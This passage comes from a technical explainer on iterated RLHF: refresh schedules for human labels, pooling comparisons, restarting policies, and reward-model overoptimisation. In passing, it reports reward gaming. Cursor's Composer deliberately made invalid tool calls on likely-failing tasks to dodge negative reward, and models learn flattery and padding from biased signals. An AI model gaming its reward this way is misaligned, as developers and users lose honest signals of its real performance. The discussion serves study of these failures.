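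This fourfold increase probably overstates the lasting effect, because a reward model can be inaccurate for reasons unrelated to the annotators. Bai and colleagues give three explanations for lower accuracy among good responses: finer distinctions demand more ability, two good responses tend to have similar scores, and the training data contain few good responses. More labels fix the shortage of good responses. A developer can find out how much of the increase will last by having a second annotator label a few hundred of the new pairs. If the two annotators agree as often as they did in the first batch, the reward model needs more data. If they agree much less often, the remaining differences between responses are small, and the next labels should go to harder prompts.

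### What users' reactions measure

A popular product generates far more user reactions than any developer could buy. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several of them, including whether a user would reply within ten minutes, react with a thumbs-up or a heart, or write a complaint. In a small study, the predictions for continuing the conversation and for thumbs-up agreed well with the reward model trained on annotators' choices. But the team concluded that none of these signals was safe to optimise directly, and they describe four biases.

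Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. A model trained on those reactions learns to reward flattery and farewells. Users also tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a sensible clarifying question and to press it once they had their answer, so their reactions favour long answers over questions. The predictors gave too much weight to how happy the user had been earlier in the conversation. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image requests.

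That last bias can make a useless predictor look good. If 90% of reactions in role-play are positive but only 40% of reactions to image requests are, a model that predicts the more common reaction for each type of conversation will be right 75% of the time on an equal mix of the two, even though it has learned nothing about which reply is better.

A user's mood and purpose can bias their reaction to a single reply, but mostly cancel out in a comparison between two responses because they affect both equally. Nie and colleagues kept two of the signals, but only as additional scores for choosing the best of several candidate replies for supervised fine-tuning.

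### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does optimise user signals directly. Its simplest case is Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model stays silent. With a chance $p$ of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

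$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so suggesting pays only when the chance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. Multiplying the two gives about the same number of accepted suggestions as the old model, which means that nearly all the benefit came from leaving out unwanted ones.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is a harder case because it edits files and runs commands on the user's behalf. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, runs automated tests for regressions, and releases the new version if it passes. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13%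 fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. The post gives no margins of error. If the reward depends on what happens to the edits, the gain in persistence is also weaker evidence of improvement.

Two gaps in the reward appeared during training. One involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file. Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success gives an average reward of −0.6, whereas a discarded example gives 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

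The other gap was that the reward never penalized Composer for asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of the reward came from the quality of the code it changed. Such questions are often the right response to a vague request, but the share of responses with an edit kept falling. Cursor noticed the fall on its monitoring charts and changed the reward function.

Meta's thumbs-up signal penalised clarifying questions and Cursor's reward encouraged too many of them, although users presumably want much the same thing from both products. The value of a clarifying question depends on what follows it, but both developers had assigned the credit to a single step.

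Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product than in a simulation, because real users complain and each exploit then serves as a bug report. The argument is convincing for failures that users or charts can reveal, but less so for code that works today and contains a security hole, because the user keeps the edit and the reward goes up.

### How long developers wait between rounds

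The projects that have published their schedules differ by a factor of several hundred.

| Project | Judgements | New policies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Annotators, in weekly batches | Five versions over the whole project |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers, continuously | About weekly for five weeks |
| Nie and colleagues | Annotators, about monthly in late 2024 | 15 versions in about 15 months |
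| Cursor Composer | Users, usually within an hour | As often as every five hours |
| Cursor Tab | Users, on each suggestion | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |

For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of collecting preferences and training. For Llama 2, it had bought labels much more often than it finished policies, with 14 weekly batches used for five versions. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta took on more annotators and they became faster, and the last four contain 55% of all the data. Counting batches therefore makes the labels seem more evenly spread across the policies than they were.

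Feedback delay limits how short the interval between updates can usefully be. Composer's users usually respond to an edit within an hour, well inside the five-hour cycle. But Cursor expects agents to work unattended on longer tasks, and if a user looked at the result a day later, their judgement would apply to a version about five releases old. Cursor expects such judgements to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will be assessing a finished piece of work.

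Cursor also has a technical reason to collect and train on data quickly. Its training method estimates how to improve the current policy from actions that policy took, and after an update those actions come from an older policy. Paid comparisons go out of date more slowly. If a labeller preferred a correct summary to a wrong one, that judgement still holds after an update, even if the new policy no longer writes wrong summaries.

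### Old samples and old labels

Several experiments measure the effect of training on outdated data, and nearly all of them vary the age of the *samples*, meaning how many updates ago the policy generated the responses. A fixed reward model or an automatic checker provides the labels and can score any response immediately. These experiments don't vary the age of the *labels*, meaning how long ago people made the judgements used to train the reward model.

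Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often they copied the latest weights into the model that generates responses. The table shows accuracy on a mathematics test and the AlpacaEval win rate as judged by GPT-4o.

| Training steps between copies | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Never copied | 53.7 | 39.4 |
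| 100 | 58.9 | Unstable |
| 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| 5 | Not run | 58.5 |
| 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 |

Copying every 10 steps was about as good as copying after every step, and for mathematics even copying only every 100 steps did no harm. Never copying was much worse on both tests. Refreshing the samples occasionally therefore gives most of the benefit.

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the same question as a way to save training time. If one set of processors generates responses while another trains on the previous batch, neither has to wait, but the samples are always slightly old. They trained small models to summarise Reddit posts and had each version of the policy generate between 1 and 64 batches before the next version took over. PPO performed best with fresh samples and got steadily worse with older ones. Online DPO was least affected by older samples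 and was the only method that learned a reasonable amount at 64 batches. Larger policies were also less affected, and with 2.8 billion parameters even the 64-batch run ended close to the best result. A larger reward model did not make training less sensitive to old samples.

Each of those runs lasted 256 batches, so 64 batches per version means four rounds of sampling. A developer with human annotators can manage about that many, and the result for the largest policy suggests that so few rounds don't necessarily ruin training. But the reward model in these runs could score every new response immediately, which human annotators can't do.

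Using samples only one step old, Noukhovitch and colleagues matched the quality of ordinary training while finishing about 25% faster on summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 40% faster with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. Waiting for labels also leaves processors idle, so they tried using that time for two or three updates on each batch. This raised the win rate for a given number of samples with the two smaller policies, though they report that such time-saving measures reduced performance.

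More recent methods tolerate much older samples. In *GAC* (2026), GRPO collapsed when the samples were 32 steps old, but adjusting the gradients kept training stable. With samples 16 steps old, this correction reached 53.7% on a set of reasoning benchmarks, against 53.8% with fresh samples, while other corrections fell 4 to 5 points short. *COPC* (2026) identifies two separate problems with old samples. The current policy would generate them less often, and the estimates of how good each step was are still based on the old policy finishing the response. Correcting both kept the gains at 64 steps and made training 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

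None of these results justifies using old labels, because correcting for a sample's age leaves the reward model's errors in place.

An experiment by Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, comes a little closer because it retrained the reward model after every 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 new labels, which a gold reward model supplied. Smaller batches gave better results when the updated model chose the next pairs by a statistical measure of how informative they were. Batch size had no clear effect with the other ways of choosing pairs. No policy changed in this experiment, so it supports frequent retraining only where each batch of labels guides the choice of the next one.

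The best available evidence on old labels comes from reward models that Nie and colleagues trained between September and December 2024. On recorded conversations, the September model lost 15 points of accuracy within a month and then stayed level. The October model also stayed level, scoring 55.7% on November's batch and 55.5% on December's. Newer labels helped somewhat, as the November model scored 61.9% on December's batch, but that was still more than 10 points below the 72.5% it scored on its own batch.

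Gradual drift in the policy alone would have produced a steadier decline, so the sudden drop suggests that each batch also had its own peculiarities. Test pairs from the batch a model was trained on share those peculiarities with its training pairs, which inflates its accuracy on that batch. Nie and colleagues also concluded that each batch contained fairly distinct preferences. Adding new batches did not reduce accuracy on old ones, which they attribute to consistent instructions to annotators.

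A developer can tell a change in the policy from a change in the labelling by including some responses from an old policy in each new batch. If the existing reward model predicts the new labels as well as before on the old responses and fails only on the new ones, the policy has changed. If it fails on both, the annotators, the instructions or the prompts have changed, and a shorter interval between rounds won't help.

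### Dividing 40,000 comparisons into rounds

Suppose a developer can afford 40,000 labels at $2 each and has to decide how many rounds to divide them into. All figures in this example are illustrative. Annotators produce 10,000 labels a week, and each round adds a week and $10,000 for sampling, retraining and checks. Each round also needs a fresh test set of 400 pairs with three labels each, which uses 1,200 of the 40,000 labels.

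| Rounds | Labels per round | Training labels in total | Of these, on an updated policy | Cost | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 38,800 | 0 | $90,000 | 5 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 35,200 | 26,400 | $120,000 | 8 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 15,200 | $280,000 | 24 |

With a single round, all the labels are for outputs from the starting policy. With four rounds, three quarters of the training labels are for outputs from updated policies. With twenty rounds, that share rises to 95%, but testing uses 60% of each batch, so the developer gets fewer training labels for updated policies than with four rounds and pays more than twice as much.

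Twenty rounds also make each batch too small. Suppose that only 2% of pairs differ in some quality the developer cares about, as in the earlier example of a policy whose answers had become nearly uniform. Establishing a 67% preference takes 29 such pairs, which requires about 1,450 training labels. A batch of 2,000 labels leaves 800 for training after testing, with about 16 useful pairs. The developer would need two rounds instead of one larger one, and would update the policy in between on weak evidence.

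If $N$ is the total number of labels, $m$ the number each round spends on testing, and $k$ the number of equal rounds, the number of training labels on updated policies is

$$(k-1)\left(\frac{N}{k} - m\right),$$

which is largest when $k = \sqrt{N/m}$. Here that is about six. The peak is flat: anything from four to eight rounds gives within 4% of the maximum, so the developer may as well choose four and save the money and the month.

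The best number of rounds depends heavily on how many labels are needed to test each one. If 100 labels were enough, the best number would be 20. If responses are so close in quality that a reliable test needs 2,500 labels, it falls to four. This is why a company with millions of users and automated tests can update several times a day, while a team with paid annotators can't.

Equal batch sizes are assumed only for convenience. Later comparisons tend to be noisier, which is a reason to make later batches larger, for instance 6,000, 8,000, 11,000 and 15,000. Under the formula, labels on any updated policy's responses also count as fresh, even if the update barely changed those responses. Before paying for the next batch, the developer should compare the new and old policies' responses to the same prompts, and keep training if they are nearly the same.

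## Retraining the reward model and the policy on the enlarged data

When a new batch of labels arrives, the developer has to decide which old and new comparisons to train on, whether to keep using any older reward models, and whether to start from the partly trained policy or from other weights. A bad decision can waste labels the developer has already paid for.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested all three decisions in one simulation. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter model already trained to imitate good answers to a public set of instructions. In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against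 it. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every configuration but one, and scored the policies on 2,000 held-out instructions.

### Pooling old comparisons with new ones

A developer can fit the reward model to the newest batch alone, to all batches pooled together, or to a fixed-size sample drawn equally from every batch. Wolf and colleagues compared these options, restarting the policy from the supervised model each time. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. All three options were far better than a single round, where the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200.

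By the fourth round, however, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons to learn from and the others had 1,000. It is fairer to compare the sample with the newest batch, since they were the same size. The sample did slightly better, so replacing three quarters of the newest comparisons with older ones did no harm. Most of the advantage of pooling therefore probably came from having more data. The newest-only configuration, however, had only four seeds, fewer than the others.

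In Bai and colleagues' matched experiment, training on a mixture of old and later comparisons worked better than training on old ones alone, which supports the same conclusion.

Old comparisons are useful partly because they contain mistakes that the policy no longer makes. If the latest summaries are nearly all accurate, a reward model trained only on them learns little about penalizing errors, and the next policy can start making those errors again without losing reward. The risk is greater if the policy restarts from the supervised model, because its first responses will resemble those in the oldest batch.

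Pooling also dilutes the newest data. With equal batches, the latest one makes up a quarter of the total after four rounds but only 7% after fifteen. A simple remedy is to give recent comparisons more weight. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the weight that makes old comparisons stand in for new ones:

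$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the responses. Pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce get more weight. They retrain the reward model with these weights at intervals during policy training, using no new samples or labels. They report better results than standard PPO and DPO on summarisation and chat.

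The weights can become so uneven that a few pairs dominate the result. If the logarithm of $w$ follows a normal distribution with a variance of 8, 40,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 13 equally weighted ones. Raising each weight to the power 0.25 increases that number to about 24,000 but weakens the correction. Reweighting makes better use of old labels, but it does not replace a refresh because it adds no evidence about responses that are missing from the data.

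### Reward models and batches at Meta

The best evidence on pooling human labels comes from Nie and colleagues, who trained each reward model for Meta's character chatbots on all the data collected so far. The table shows the percentage of annotators' choices that each of four successive models predicted. The first figure in each cell is for pre-recorded conversations and the second is for live ones.

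| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

Each time the team added a batch, accuracy on that batch rose by 12 to 17 points. The largest drop on an older batch from one model to the next was 2 points, on live conversations in the October batch.

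Newer data also did little to improve accuracy on older batches. Adding three further batches raised accuracy on September's recorded conversations by only 1.7 points. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, all the batches came from one labeller and one pool of instructions, so every comparison could help the model learn the same preferences. Meta's batches differed from one another, and pooling them mainly preserved what the model had learned from earlier ones.

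The table in Nie and colleagues' paper shows that keeping the old data did almost no harm. It doesn't show how much accuracy the old data added, because they did not report a reward model trained on the December batch alone.

### A test to run every round

A developer can build the same table one row at a time, using the 400 triple-labelled test pairs that each round already sets aside.

1. Before training, separate the test pairs by conversation, so that no prompt appears in both the training and test data.
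2. Measure how often the existing reward model predicts the new test labels.
3. Train a new reward model on all the old and new training comparisons, and measure it on the new test set and on every earlier one.
4. Train another reward model on the new batch alone, as a check on whether the old data still help.

| Existing model on new batch | New model on new batch | New model on old batches | Likely explanation |
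|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Steady | The refresh supplied missing information |
| High | High | Steady | The existing model already covered these responses |
| Low | Low | Steady | Too few new labels, noisy labels or many near-ties |
| Low | High | Falling | New labels conflict with old ones |

In the last case, the developer should check whether the instructions or the annotators changed before blaming the policy. If the change was intended, for example because the company now wants shorter answers, someone should replace or remove the old labels on that point because they are wrong for the new goal.

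Both reward models should be tested on the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they differ affect the gap in accuracy. Suppose the new model corrects 90 of the old one's errors among 400 pairs and makes 41 new ones. Accuracy rises by 12.25 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{90+41}/400$, or 2.9 points, so a gain like Meta's is easy to detect. Small losses are harder to detect. If the two models differ on 15% of the pairs in an old test set of the same size, the standard error is 1.9 points, and a 2-point fall could be due to chance. Combining four such test sets halves that error.

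A new reward model can also beat the old one only because it had more data. To check, the developer can retrain it with the new batch after removing an equal number of old comparisons. If accuracy on the new test set stays nearly as high, the gain came from the new responses rather than the larger total.

### Different data for the reward model and for DPO

For Llama 3, Meta trained each round's reward model on all the available preference data, but trained the policy with DPO mainly on the latest batches, which came from the best models of earlier rounds. Meta said it favored recent pairs because they more closely match the outputs of the policy being trained.

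The rule makes sense because the two kinds of training use a comparison differently. Suppose an old pair contains one response worth 5 out of 10 and another worth 3, and the policy now writes responses worth 8. A reward model learns from the pair that the first response is better, which is still true and may help it judge other responses. The update that DPO makes on the same pair is

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(s(x,y_l) - s(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\Big],$$

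where $s$ is the policy's implied score. The update pushes the policy towards the response worth 5, although the policy already does better. At the start of a DPO run the implied scores are all zero, so the factor $\sigma$ equals one half for every pair, old or new. If three quarters of the pairs are old, they supply about three quarters of the first updates.

Other projects do keep old pairs for DPO. Dong and colleagues add each round's pairs to the existing dataset. Xiong and colleagues likewise update the policy on everything collected so far, and note that Meta kept its 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the Llama 2 mixture throughout. Old pairs are least likely to hurt when their preferred responses are still better than what the policy generates, for example because skilled writers or a stronger model wrote them. Old pairs can also be necessary when the latest batch is small. A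 developer who is unsure can train one policy with the old pairs and one without, then have annotators compare their responses.

Meta also discarded every pair in which annotators rated the preferred response only slightly or marginally better, for both the reward model and DPO. As the policy improves and near-ties become more common, this filter removes a larger share of each new batch, so old comparisons make up more of a pooled dataset.

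### Reusing earlier reward models

A developer could also combine the reward models instead of pooling the data. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways to do this: averaging the scores of all the models so far, taking the lowest of those scores, and averaging the models' weights to make a single model. With 70-million-parameter reward models, the average score and the averaged weights did about as well as using only the latest model. With 160 million parameters, the average score and the lowest score both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they did nearly as well as pooling the data.

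Combining scores from several reward models slows policy training, because every model must score every response. Averaging the models' weights avoids this. Pooling the data slows reward model training, because each round trains on the earlier comparisons again. Over four equal rounds, the reward model processes ten batches of comparisons instead of four. When people supply the labels, the extra computing usually costs much less than the labels.

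Taking the lowest score across reward models also requires care because each model's scores have an arbitrary offset. If one model scores two responses at 1 and 2 while another scores them at 6 and 5, the lowest score comes from the first model both times, and the second model's opposite ranking has no effect. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt before taking the minimum removes the offset.

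For most developers, one reward model trained on all the data is the simplest good choice. Earlier reward models are most useful when the old comparisons are no longer available, for example because a data licence has expired.

### Where to restart the policy

The policy can restart from the supervised model, continue from the last round's final policy, or start from an average of the last round's initial and final weights. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the supervised model was the most robust. Continuing from the last policy worked worst. After it overoptimised again in the second round, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from averaged weights improved results steadily and did better with the larger reward model, but the seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover.

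Early damage can last for the same reason that REBEL's KL penalty weakened from round to round. When each round measures the penalty from its own starting policy, the rewards add up, so at the exact optimum the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y) + \dots + r_k(x,y))/\beta},$$

where $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the successive reward models. The first one's errors remain in the sum however accurate the later ones are. If every round restarts from the supervised model, the exponent contains only $r_k/\beta$, and the earlier errors disappear.

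Suppose the first reward model scores padded answers 1 point above concise ones, while annotators in fact prefer concise answers by 0.2 points. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first round multiplies the odds of a padded answer over a concise one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the policy continues from there, a second round with a perfectly corrected reward model reduces that factor only to $e^8$, or about 3,000, and it would take five corrected rounds to return to the original odds. If the policy instead restarts from the original model, one corrected round reduces the odds to about a seventh of their original value.

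Measuring the penalty from the supervised model in every round keeps drift from adding up across rounds, even if the policy keeps its latest weights. But if only one answer in 22,000 is concise, the policy may still fail to recover, because PPO will rarely sample one to reinforce. Wolf and colleagues likewise attribute the poor results of later rounds to the policy's loss of variety.

Restarting wastes the computation used to train the last policy, because each round has to repeat much of the same learning. Meta preserves some of the last policy's progress through the training data. For Llama 3, it drew between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt, usually from the best recent model, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. It then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on those responses before DPO. Nie and colleagues similarly start each version from Llama 3.1 70B and rebuild the set of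 selected responses from the latest user traffic. They also include responses from a parallel series of 405-billion-parameter models, so the smaller production model can learn from a stronger one.

This approach carries over the last policy's text instead of its weights, so the developer can inspect and filter that text. It can also carry over unwanted patterns, such as the phrase "OMG", which Nie and colleagues found in about 4% of responses. They therefore clean both the fine-tuning data and the training prompts, which helped cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%.

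### What four simulated rounds leave untested

Wolf and colleagues found that gains flattened after about three rounds and that some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration. In the pooled runs that restarted from the supervised model, the average proxy and gold scores drew closer with each round. But the full distributions of the two scores still diverged as the policy moved far from its starting point.

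Further rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to converge. Ideally, they would reach a reward model that stays the same when the developer trains a policy against it, labels the policy's responses and refits. By a known theorem, repeated retraining converges to such a point if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO does not generally satisfy this condition. A weak KL penalty makes the problem worse, since at the exact optimum, increasing the score gap between two responses by 0.1 multiplies their relative probability by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and by 22,000 when it is 0.01.

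The penalty in the simulation was far weaker still, at 0.0001, so moving to a KL divergence of 200 reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. The advantage of pooling was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Many developers would stop earlier, so they may see a smaller difference.

The models were also small, and the reward models had at most two fifths as many parameters as the policy. By contrast, Nie and colleagues' preference models and production policy each have 70 billion parameters. When the reward models roughly doubled in size, ensembles went from no better than a single reward model to nearly as good as pooling, so the ranking of methods could change again at production scale.

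The gold reward model also limits the experiment. Its labels are correct by definition, so the simulation tests whether a reward model extrapolates badly, but not whether annotators misjudge. If the gold model gives long answers higher scores, a policy that learns to pad its answers counts as improved. The gold model ranks two nearly equal responses as consistently as two very different ones, while human labels become noisier as the policy improves. The gold model's scoring also never changes between rounds, so the simulation cannot show what happens when a developer pools labels that contradict each other. Meta's table is reassuring on that point, but only for a team that deliberately kept its instructions consistent.

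### Updating the reward during policy training

Several methods from 2026 update the reward during a training run instead of waiting for the next batch of human labels. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that an evaluator trained on earlier responses is worse at telling later ones apart. The methods differ most in what grades the new responses.

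| Method | Source of new supervision | Errors it may leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| IPVRM | Automatic answer checker | Bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer |
| Online MetaRM | Human critiques written before training | Flaws that the critiques do not cover |
| EvoRS | AI judge and AI designer | Mistakes that the two share |
| SAVE | The reward model's own scores | Its own confident mistakes |

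Automatic checks provide the strongest supervision. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a reward model called IPVRM to predict, from a partly written solution, whether the final answer will be correct. As the policy changes, they keep updating IPVRM on new solutions that a program has marked right or wrong. They weight the solutions to each problem so that the correct and wrong groups count equally. If 90% are correct, each correct solution gets a weight of 0.1 and each wrong one 0.9. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, adding IPVRM to GRPO raised average accuracy on mathematics tests from 33.5% to 36.3%. The method suits only tasks whose answers a program can check.

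In Online MetaRM, from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the policy is itself a judge that writes a critique of two responses and then picks one. Such judges often pick the right response for bad reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. People had already written critiques for part of the training data. Another language model scores how well the judge's main points match theirs, and MetaRM learns to predict that score for pairs without a human critique.

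At each training step, the developers update MetaRM on the judge's latest critiques of the response pairs that also have human critiques. An otherwise similar version that they never updated started out about as accurate but gradually got worse. The updates and extra scoring made each step 26% slower for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% slower for a 32-billion-parameter one. A written critique can be used to grade any number of later attempts at the same task, whereas a preference label applies only to the two responses the annotator saw. It is therefore worth considering a labelling form that asks annotators for written reasons.

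*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises a whole scoring system for creative writing and role-play. A language model scores responses against written criteria. Every five training steps, a second model, the designer, examines recent responses and their scores, looks for a weakness and proposes several repairs. For instance, if the policy has begun inventing statistics, adding "supports its claims" to the criteria may barely lower a high overall score, whereas a fixed penalty for unsupported figures will lower it noticeably. The system then rescores the same responses under each proposal and keeps the current version unless a proposal does better.

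Training raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's score on a role-play benchmark from 60.9 to 65.7. When Li and colleagues used the final scoring system from the first training step onward, the policy scored only 60.6. Criteria that suit a late policy apparently do not suit an early one, which supports updating the reward as training proceeds. Forcing an update when no proposal was better lowered the score by 1.8 points. However, no person labelled the new responses, and AI judges also scored the benchmark, so a preference shared by these models would look like progress.

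SAVE, a method from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses no outside judgement during training. The reward model scores each new response, labels it good or bad depending on whether the score is above or below its own expected score for that prompt, and trains on these labels. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, so sharpening existing judgements can evidently help a little. But if a fluent false answer scores 1.2 when the expected score is 0.5, the update counts that answer as good and reinforces the error.

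Two other methods change how or when updates happen, though neither by itself supplies new human preferences. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model's scoring layer, which avoids retraining the whole model each round. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches from training the policy to improving the scoring criteria when responses keep receiving nearly identical rewards.

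The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on "shared shortcuts". The human test sets from each round provide that evidence. A developer who updates the reward model automatically between rounds can test each update on these sets and reject any that lowers accuracy. The newest test set matters most, and it needs replacing once the policy's responses no longer resemble those in it.

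## Detecting when the policy has moved beyond what the reward model can score

A reward model can be accurate on average and still give misleading scores to the responses that training favours. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose the policy writes 16 equally good responses to a prompt, and each score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The developer keeps the response with the highest score. The largest of 16 such errors averages about 1.77, so the chosen response is overrated by about 1.77 points on average. If new labels halve the errors, this falls to about 0.88. The overrating grows slowly with the number of responses, averaging 3.24 points for 1,000 responses with the original errors.

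Real responses differ in quality, so part of the top-scoring response's lead is genuine. If true quality and the reward model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 responses scores 2.5 points above average but is only 1.25 points better. Halving the errors raises the real gain to 1.58 points. Independent errors like these waste some of the optimisation, but a higher score still means a better response on average, so they can't explain why training too hard produced the garbled summaries that Stiennon and colleagues saw.

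Reward model errors shared by all responses with some feature are harmful because the policy can produce more of that feature, whereas overrating every response to a prompt equally does no harm. Suppose the labelled answers run from 50 to 200 words and the longer one usually wins, so the reward model learns to add one point per 100 words. Suppose also that annotators stop caring about length at 200 words. A 600-word answer then always gets 4 undeserved points. Another 10,000 comparisons between answers of under 200 words would only confirm the pattern, but a few hundred that included 600-word answers could correct it.

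Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such an error. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain kind of bad response once in 10,000 responses, and the reward model overrates it by 1 point but scores everything else correctly. The mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is only 0.0001. But with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, a 1-point error raises the odds of the bad response about 22,000-fold, as with the padded answers earlier, and the optimal policy gives it 69% of the time. Doubling the penalty or halving the error reduces this to 1.5%.

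*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result, showing that the loss from an imperfect reward model grows exponentially with the reward model's error and with the inverse of the KL penalty. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) shows for a small neural network that low error on reference data does not guarantee a good policy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reward models for reasoning tasks, warns that accuracy scores may not match performance in use. Developers therefore need to check the responses that training has made common.

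### How true quality rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the first systematic account of overoptimisation. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

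They measured distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ and found that the gain in gold score, $R$, followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast true quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it as the policy moves away. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$. (Gao and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $\beta$ already stands for the KL penalty here.) Gao and colleagues attribute $b$ mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. Independent noise mostly lowers $a$.

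Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the distance at which true quality peaks:

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{a/b - 1}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning, for example, true quality peaks at a KL divergence of 20 with a gain of 0.90, and the gain disappears by a KL divergence of 148. If a better reward model lowers $b$ to 0.16, the peak moves to a KL divergence of 70 and the gain there rises to 1.34, so a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much more training.

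In reinforcement learning, $a$ barely changed as the reward model grew, while $b$ fell smoothly. More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients did not follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The gold score rose less for a 6-billion-parameter policy than for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

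Gao and colleagues also used the curve to estimate the value of refreshing. If $k$ rounds share a total distance $d$, and each new reward model is as good near its own starting policy as the first one was, the final gain increases by

$$b\,d \log k.$$

In the example, splitting the distance to the first peak into four rounds would raise the gain from 0.90 to 2.14. Running each round to its own peak would give four times the gain of one round. These predictions are too optimistic because they assume constant coefficients. Wolf and colleagues found that gains flattened after about three rounds. The formula also implies that refreshing does not change the loss due to random noise.

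### What later work adds

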